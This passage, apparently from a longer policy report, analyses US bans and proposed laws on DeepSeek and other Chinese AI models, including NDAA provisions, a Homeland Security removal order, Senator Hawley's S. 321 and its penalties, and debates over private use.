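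Some summaries omit this difference. *AI Supply Chain and Security*, by the law firm Freshfields, put all these companies under its definition of "Covered AI", and the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* described a prohibition on systems from all four countries. The statute makes only the DeepSeek and High-Flyer ban mandatory. A cautious contractor might still follow the wider reading, since the secretary can extend the ban at any time.

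The secretary may waive the ban case by case for scientific research, for testing and evaluation that national security requires, for counterterrorism and other military operations, and for "mission critical functions", which could cover a great deal. The secretary must take whatever steps he considers necessary to reduce the risk from each waiver.

A separate provision for the intelligence agencies uses wording close to that of H.R. 1121. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604* gives the director of national intelligence 60 days to write standards for removing "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service" from national security systems, including those that contractors run for the agencies. The standards must include exceptions for national security and research. Congress dropped the reference to High-Flyer but kept the word "application",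 which again leaves it unclear whether the ban covers the model's weights. The law's ban is therefore narrower for the intelligence agencies than for the Pentagon, although a leak from the agencies could do at least as much damage.

### The Homeland Security order

Most civilian agencies remained free to use DeepSeek until Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin issued Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01, dated 24 July 2026. He issued it under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which lets a cabinet official order agencies to stop buying a supplier's products and remove those they have, after a council of federal agencies studies the supplier and recommends action. The public learned of the order only in October, and the Federal Register printed it on 20 October under the title "Notice of Order Regarding Exclusion and Removal of DeepSeek Products". Chen (2026),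 in *Homeland Security bans DeepSeek use in federal civilian agencies*, noted that the news came a couple of days after DeepSeek released a new model, but the release did not prompt the order, which was already signed in July.

Agencies must immediately exclude DeepSeek and its affiliates from procurement, including from lists of approved products and online marketplaces. They must also remove any products they already have from these companies, or seek an exception. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) quotes the order as covering "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", so agencies also have to check whether tools they bought from American companies were built with DeepSeek.

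The order does not cover national security systems or systems for the most closely held intelligence. The 2018 law leaves those to the defense secretary and the director of national intelligence. Private companies and individuals may still use DeepSeek, as The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes.

Most of the department's reasons concern data. It wrote that DeepSeek keeps its servers in China, that Chinese law gives the authorities wide access to private companies' systems, and that prompts from federal employees or vendors could yield "actionable intelligence". It also cited security research that found critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app. The department's sources include DeepSeek's privacy policy and a House select committee report, so the Select Committee's work contributed to a binding ban.

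These reasons support removing the app but do little to justify removing an American product that runs a DeepSeek model on American servers. For such products, the department argued instead that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". The malware claim is speculative. CAISI's results on hijacked agents and CrowdStrike's on insecure code are better evidence of vulnerabilities, though they show that the models are weak or erratic, not that they were sabotaged.

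An agency had 60 days to request an exception from CISA, with a "compelling justification" such as harm to an essential function. If that period began on 24 July, it ended on 22 September, four weeks before the order appeared in the Federal Register. If it began on publication, it would run to 19 December. Bot Mutiny found nothing in the notice to settle which date applies. Agencies may have known of the order since July, but a vendor reading about it in October could have been too late to ask its customer to request an exception.

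China's foreign ministry accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security".

### A contractor with a distilled model

A hypothetical American company sells agencies a tool that summarizes public comments on proposed rules. It built the tool by putting several hundred thousand questions to a downloaded copy of R1 and training an American open-weight model on the answers. The tool runs on the company's own servers in the United States, and no text goes to DeepSeek. The company could instead have used R1 itself or one of the small models that DeepSeek distilled from it. The table gives the most natural reading of each rule for a contractor running the model in a system that the rule covers.

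| Rule | R1 itself, downloaded | Small model distilled by DeepSeek | Model the company trained on R1's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 1121, for executive agencies | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| NDAA section 1532, for the Pentagon | Banned | Banned | Probably allowed |
| NDAA section 6604, for intelligence agencies | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
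| Order 2026-01, for civilian agencies | Banned | Banned | Probably banned |

H.R. 1121 poses little risk to the company, because its tool is not the DeepSeek application and neither High-Flyer nor a High-Flyer subsidiary made it.

At the Pentagon, whether a model is banned depends on who developed it. Section 1532 bans R1 and the small models because DeepSeek developed them. Freshfields warned that the phrase "successor AI" raises complex questions, and a distilled model is in some sense R1's descendant. But the statute covers successors "developed by" DeepSeek, and the contractor trained the other model itself. If the contractor runs R1 to produce more training answers as part of its work on the contract, it is still using covered AI to perform that contract, even though the model it delivers may be lawful.

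The order probably forbids the same tool at a civilian agency, because it covers products "developed using DeepSeek implementations" and the company used R1 to develop the tool. An "implementation" could mean only a DeepSeek model running inside the product, but that reading fits poorly with "developed using". If the order does cover the tool, the agency must remove it or obtain an exception, even though no data reaches China and the model may have lost some of R1's censorship, as the distilled model in Albergotti's account did.

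Enforcing this would be difficult. A distilled model does not identify the model it was distilled from, so the agency mostly has to rely on what the company reports. Even Anysphere's much more direct borrowing from Moonshot became public only through an outsider. Freshfields expects that defense contractors and their subcontractors will have to certify compliance, and a false certification could bring liability under the False Claims Act, which penalizes companies that deceive the government to obtain its money. That gives a company a strong reason to ask its suppliers where their models came from, though asking does not help much when a supplier does not know.

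### What a new statute would add

H.R. 1121's main remaining contribution would be permanence, since a later secretary could rescind the order without asking Congress. The bill might also cover national security systems in civilian departments outside the intelligence community, which neither the order nor the defense law covers. But it has an exception for national security activities, and it probably covers only the app. For civilian systems already under the order, the bill's rule would be narrower than the current one.

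Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi introduced the No Adversarial AI Act in the House in June 2025. It would turn the committee's recommendation 10 into law. The council that studied DeepSeek under the 2018 law would publish a list of AI from adversary countries. Agencies could not buy or use anything on the list without an exception for purposes such as research or critical missions. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026), Moolenaar welcomed the order and said his bill would go further "by banning all foreign adversary AI models from federal IT systems".

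This would address the complaint about singling out one company by putting Qwen and Kimi under the same rule as DeepSeek. It would also cost more than banning DeepSeek alone, because Chinese developers together make many of the cheap open-weight models that American software companies build on. A company that sells to both private customers and the government might have to maintain two versions of its product or drop the Chinese models altogether. Supporters of the bill would see that as a benefit, since federal purchasing could create demand for American alternatives. Their argument is reasonable, but it depends on those alternatives being good and cheap enough.

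Industry has fought harder over such general rules than it did over H.R. 1121. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected that GSA's draft of a standard clause for government AI contracts might exclude open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026. According to the law firm Wiley, it sets requirements for the origin, ownership and foreign control of some open models, but the main contractor does not have to pass them on to its subcontractors (*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, 2026). On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, arguing that they lower costs across many industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

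The annual defense bill (NDAA) is the most likely way for Moolenaar's measure to pass quickly, because it carried the first DeepSeek bans. Both chambers had versions of the fiscal 2027 NDAA by mid-July (Field, 2026, *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*). In his October statement, however, Moolenaar still presented the No Adversarial AI Act as a separate bill awaiting passage and did not mention the NDAA. Unless Congress passes the No Adversarial AI Act on its own or as part of another measure by 3 January 2027, it will lapse along with H.R. 1121.

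## Senator Hawley's bill to cut American AI off from China

Senator Hawley's bill, S. 321, would restrict the use of DeepSeek by private companies and individuals, which government procurement bans do not. The *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* would limit Americans' imports from China, exports to China, research partnerships and investments. Its three main parts have separate start dates and penalties, and news reports often mixed them up.

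### What the bill would ban

Starting 180 days after enactment, Section 3 would ban importing AI technology or intellectual property developed or produced in China, and exporting American AI technology or intellectual property there. The Commerce Department would have 90 days to write the regulations. The text has no exception for personal use or published research. The penalty clause mentions licenses, but the bill does not set up a way to get one.

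Section 4 would take effect immediately. It would bar US citizens, permanent residents, and American companies and universities from doing AI research or development in China, or working anywhere with or for an "entity of concern". That term covers the Chinese government and its affiliates, and every university, laboratory and company organized under Chinese law. A second clause would ban them from transferring information about AI research to or from China or such an entity.

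Section 5 would bar Americans, starting a year after enactment, from knowingly holding a stake in certain Chinese companies or lending to them. The ban would apply to companies that do AI research or sell products based on it, but only if they also help the Chinese military use civilian technology, help develop surveillance, or are "implicated in human rights abuses", a phrase the bill leaves undefined. Summaries often omit this second condition, though it makes the ban much narrower. The ban would also cover indirect holdings and derivatives, so an investor could violate it by investing through a fund.

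All three sections depend on the bill's definition of AI. It starts from an existing legal definition, adds a list of examples, and ends with a catch-all for any other program or automated system that "uses computation as whole or part of a system to determine outcomes". The catch-all also covers software that aids decisions, collects data or "otherwise interact[s] with humans". A spreadsheet that totals a household budget counts as AI under this definition, as does an online order form. Gupta and Reddie concluded that the definition covers all software.

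The bill's definition of AI technology also includes computers, chips and hard drives built to run AI. If all software is AI, a laptop assembled in China is AI technology, and section 3 would ban importing it. Hawley almost certainly did not intend that, and a court would look for a narrower reading. The bill also has smaller drafting errors. It refers to a "tenor processing unit", presumably meaning a tensor processing unit, a type of AI chip, and one of its definitions cites the wrong section.

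### The penalties

| Part of the bill | Criminal penalty | Civil penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Section 3: imports and exports | If willful, a fine of up to $1 million; for an individual, up to 20 years in prison, or both | Up to $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater |
| Section 4: research | A fine of up to $100 million for an organization or $1 million for an individual; no prison term | A further fine of up to the same amount, plus triple damages and costs |
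| Section 5: ownership and lending | If willful, a fine of up to $1 million; for an individual, up to 20 years in prison, or both | Up to $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater |

Section 3 of the bill uses the penalties in the export control statute (the U.S. Code's *Penalties*), and section 5 uses those in the emergency powers statute (the U.S. Code's *Penalties* (2023)). The bill itself does not mention prison.

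Besides paying the fine, anyone who violated Section 4 would forfeit any federal license, contract, grant or public benefit, and could not receive federal grants or loans for five years. The offense carries no prison term, but the bill would add it to the list of "aggravated felonies" in immigration law, which generally make noncitizens, including permanent residents, deportable.

Futurism wrongly combined section 3's prison term with section 4's $100 million fine, as if one act of importing could bring both. The law firm McGuireWoods also wrongly applied the fine to all three parts of the bill in *Hawley Proposes Bill Limiting American and Chinese Interaction on AI*.

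### Would downloading DeepSeek mean 20 years in prison?

Days after Hawley introduced the bill, 404 Media's *Senator Hawley Proposes Jail Time for People Who Download DeepSeek* reported that anyone who knowingly downloaded a Chinese model could get up to 20 years in prison. Other outlets repeated the claim, and TechSpot correctly traced it to the export control statute. Twenty years is the maximum under section 3, but to convict a student who downloaded R1's weights after the ban took effect, a prosecutor would have to prove both that a download is an import and that the student acted willfully.

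The bill does not define "importation", so it is unclear whether the ban covers downloads. The strongest reason to include them is that section 3 covers software and intellectual property, which now mostly cross borders as data. But the bill borrows a definition of "export" that expressly includes transmission "in any manner" and has nothing similar for imports, and courts tend to resolve real doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favor. The file's location could also matter, because if the student used an American website that already held a copy, the weights did not cross the border during the download. The Commerce Department's regulations might have settled these points. The ban covers importing, not possession or use, so a student who had downloaded R1 before it took effect could keep using it.

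The statute requires that a person act "willfully", not "knowingly" as 404 Media wrote. In export cases, courts generally take "willfully" to mean that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. A student who had never heard of the ban would not meet that test. A student who downloaded the model after reading about the ban might, but a court could still impose a much shorter sentence or only a fine.

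The civil penalty is a more realistic worry because it does not require willfulness. If a download counts as an import, a student who knew nothing about the law could still owe up to $300,000. Section 4 might also apply to a student who downloaded R1's technical paper from DeepSeek's own website, since that might count as transferring research information "directly" from an entity of concern. That could bring a fine of up to $1 million but no prison term.

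### A joint paper and a public code library

Section 4 of Senator Hawley's bill would ban an American professor from writing a paper on image recognition with colleagues at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Tsinghua is an entity of concern because it is organized under Chinese law, so the ban would apply even if the project had no military use. A professor who intentionally collaborated would violate the ban even without knowing that the collaboration was illegal. The fine could reach $1 million, and for many researchers losing federal grants would be just as serious.

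The professor could also face prison under section 3. The bill counts any copyrighted work as intellectual property, which would include a draft paper, so emailing the draft to Beijing would arguably be an export of intellectual property that could contribute to AI. The borrowed definition of "export" plainly covers email, so the prosecutor would not face the uncertainty raised by the student's download. The prosecutor would still have to prove that the professor acted willfully.

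The bill's effect is less clear when a company publishes code on a public website and engineers at Alibaba download it. Gupta and Reddie treat this as an export. The company could point out that the definition, in the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, describes exports of items already "subject to controls", and that existing export rules generally exempt published code. But the definition lists only what the term "includes", and S. 321 has no exception for publication. Section 4 threatens the company less, because its transfer clause covers information sent "directly" to a Chinese entity, which hardly describes code posted for everyone. Some companies would probably block Chinese users to be safe, but Gupta and Reddie note that startups and universities may lack the means.

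Under Hawley's bill, accepting code would be riskier for an American company than publishing it. If the company added an Alibaba engineer's bug fix to its software library, it could be both importing Chinese technology and collaborating with an entity of concern.

The definition of "export" also covers releasing source code to a foreign person inside the United States, so an American AI laboratory might commit a violation just by showing its code to a Chinese student. Gupta and Reddie asked whether Chinese students could still work in these laboratories.

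### The arguments for and against

Hawley argued in his office's *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* (2025) that money and data flowing into Chinese AI would eventually be used against the United States. He wanted to cut China off from American ingenuity. The Latin Times reported that he also asked why the country was letting companies like Microsoft help China build DeepSeek and other AI. Microsoft runs a research laboratory in China, but Hawley offered no evidence that it had helped DeepSeek. The documents Moolenaar cited a year later, about Nvidia's engineers, were better evidence for the general claim that American companies were helping China build AI.

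The main argument for the bill's breadth is that a ban on the technology itself would be harder to evade. Earlier measures named particular Chinese companies, and China worked around them through others, according to a Fox News report carried by WFIN's *DeepSeek fallout*. The argument works well for advanced chips, which are physical objects made by a few manufacturers, but less well for code and research papers, which anyone can copy and which reach China through third countries regardless of American law.

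Gupta and Reddie objected mainly that American AI is built partly with Chinese code. Engineers at Chinese organizations have contributed code to PyTorch, the most popular library for building neural networks, and to NumPy, which handles much of the underlying arithmetic. A Chinese group created and mainly maintains two widely used libraries for analyzing images. To avoid importing such contributions, an American company would first have to find them, and the government has struggled to trace the origins of software even after requiring lists of components in 2021. Gupta and Reddie also doubted that the small federal enforcement teams could police such a broad ban.

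Researchers found that 19 percent of American AI papers had a Chinese co-author, while 10 percent of Chinese papers had an American one. Each joint paper counts in both percentages, so the difference means that China published almost twice as many papers. It does not show, as the researchers suggested, that Americans more often seek out Chinese partners. A ban would still affect a larger share of American research than of Chinese research, which is a stronger argument against the bill.

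Gupta and Reddie also warned that section 3 would end a long-standing protection for basic research. Under a presidential directive, NSDD-189, research meant for open publication has generally been exempt from export controls. They wrote that AI companies now turn basic research into products within days. If so, a defender of the bill could argue that exempting basic research would let much of the useful knowledge past the controls. But the same exemption lets Americans read and build on Chinese work. DeepSeek published R1's weights and its method, and section 3 would make it harder for Americans to learn from them, while people in other countries still could.

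Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told 404 Media that the bill attacked the idea of scientific exchange with China and threatened researchers and users with "potentially ruinous penalties". In July 2026, when officials were again discussing a ban on Chinese models, JP Schnapper-Casteras of the Atlantic Council compared the idea to Hawley's bill and argued for punishing fraud and theft instead. He is general counsel of a venture capital firm that invests in technology, an industry that has a stake in cheap models. That month, the startup accelerator Y Combinator cited a survey in which almost half the founders who responded used open-weight models in their products.

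Much of Hawley's case would also support a narrower bill. Such a bill could define AI without the catch-all, protect published research, and ban joint work only with Chinese institutions that have military ties, much as section 5 already limits the ban on investment.

### What happened to its aims

The Senate referred the bill to the Judiciary Committee on 29 January 2025, and LegiList (2025) shows no action since. LegiScan (2025) lists Hawley as the only sponsor. Hawley has since turned to AI's domestic effects. In November 2026 he urged Senate Republicans to act before they lost their majority, and his proposals included a pause on building data centers, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026).

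Congress has come closest to Hawley's aims in restricting investment. The fiscal 2026 NDAA included the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, thought the act might be the NDAA's most significant step toward separating the US and Chinese economies. It builds on Treasury Department rules that followed a 2023 order by President Biden. Those rules ban some investments in Chinese AI and require investors to report others, depending on the computing power used to train a system or its intended use. The COINS Act gives Treasury clear authority to change the rules and authorizes $150 million a year for two years to run the program. Treasury may also widen the range of foreign companies covered and publish a database of them, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity*.

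Gupta and Reddie described section 5 of Hawley's bill as writing the Biden administration's Treasury rule into law, but that rule applies mainly based on the AI system, while section 5 applied based on what the Chinese company did. Section 5 would also have forced Americans to sell existing stakes.

Chip policy moved away from what Hawley wanted. Congress dropped a proposal from the NDAA requiring chipmakers to serve American buyers before exporting there, and President Trump then announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. By June 2026 the Chinese authorities were themselves stopping domestic AI companies from buying advanced chips the United States had approved, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026). In May, Senator Banks's office (2026) promoted the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would ban exports of the most capable AI chips to foreign adversaries. The act covers a small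 part of what S. 321 would, but it avoids the problem of controlling published code.

Hawley's research ban has made the least progress. Kraus's survey of recent measures to separate American and Chinese technology includes limits on batteries, drones and bulk personal data, but no general ban on joint AI research.

### Private use in late 2026

In 2025, Trump administration officials considered several ways to discourage private companies from using Chinese models. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), one was to put Chinese laboratories on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts dealings with foreign companies. Another was an executive order that would let companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for a breach. Officials who wanted to avoid regulation blocked these ideas.

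The debate resumed in July 2026, when Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that nearly matched the best American ones at a much lower price. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* described the options under discussion, including an emergency declaration and the "puzzling idea of imposing export controls on imports". S. 321 would have avoided that problem by banning imports directly. The article recommended requiring safety tests for all capable models, American or Chinese, and keeping those that failed off the market. This would address weaknesses like those CAISI found, but would not reduce dependence on Chinese suppliers.

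Some members of Congress cared more about dependence. In a letter that month, Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, warned about American companies' growing reliance on Chinese models. Prokerala's *US senator warns against Chinese AI models* reports that he asked for wider limits on their use by government contractors. This was a more modest request than Hawley's ban. The White House omitted open models from the AI framework that Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) described in August.

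By November the Treasury Department and the White House science office had discussed a milder measure, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). It would require American companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. The aim was to discourage use through publicity, without a ban that might anger industry or Beijing. Reuters could not establish whether the plan had much support or would become a formal rule. Moolenaar welcomed it, saying that risks remained even when American companies ran the models on their own systems.

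Chinese AI models were already widely used. In October they were the three most popular models on OpenRouter, an AI model marketplace. Airbnb, one of the companies that received letters from the House committee chairmen, told Reuters that it relied overwhelmingly on American models and ran the Chinese ones through US providers. Disclosing the use of Chinese models would be little burden for such a company unless customers objected.

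The rule's drafters would still have to decide what counts as a Chinese model. Thomson Reuters said it had "substantially retrained" the Qwen model it uses and ran it entirely on its own infrastructure. Many companies could avoid disclosure if retraining a model exempted them. Without that exemption, companies would have to trace each model's origins, which some do not know.
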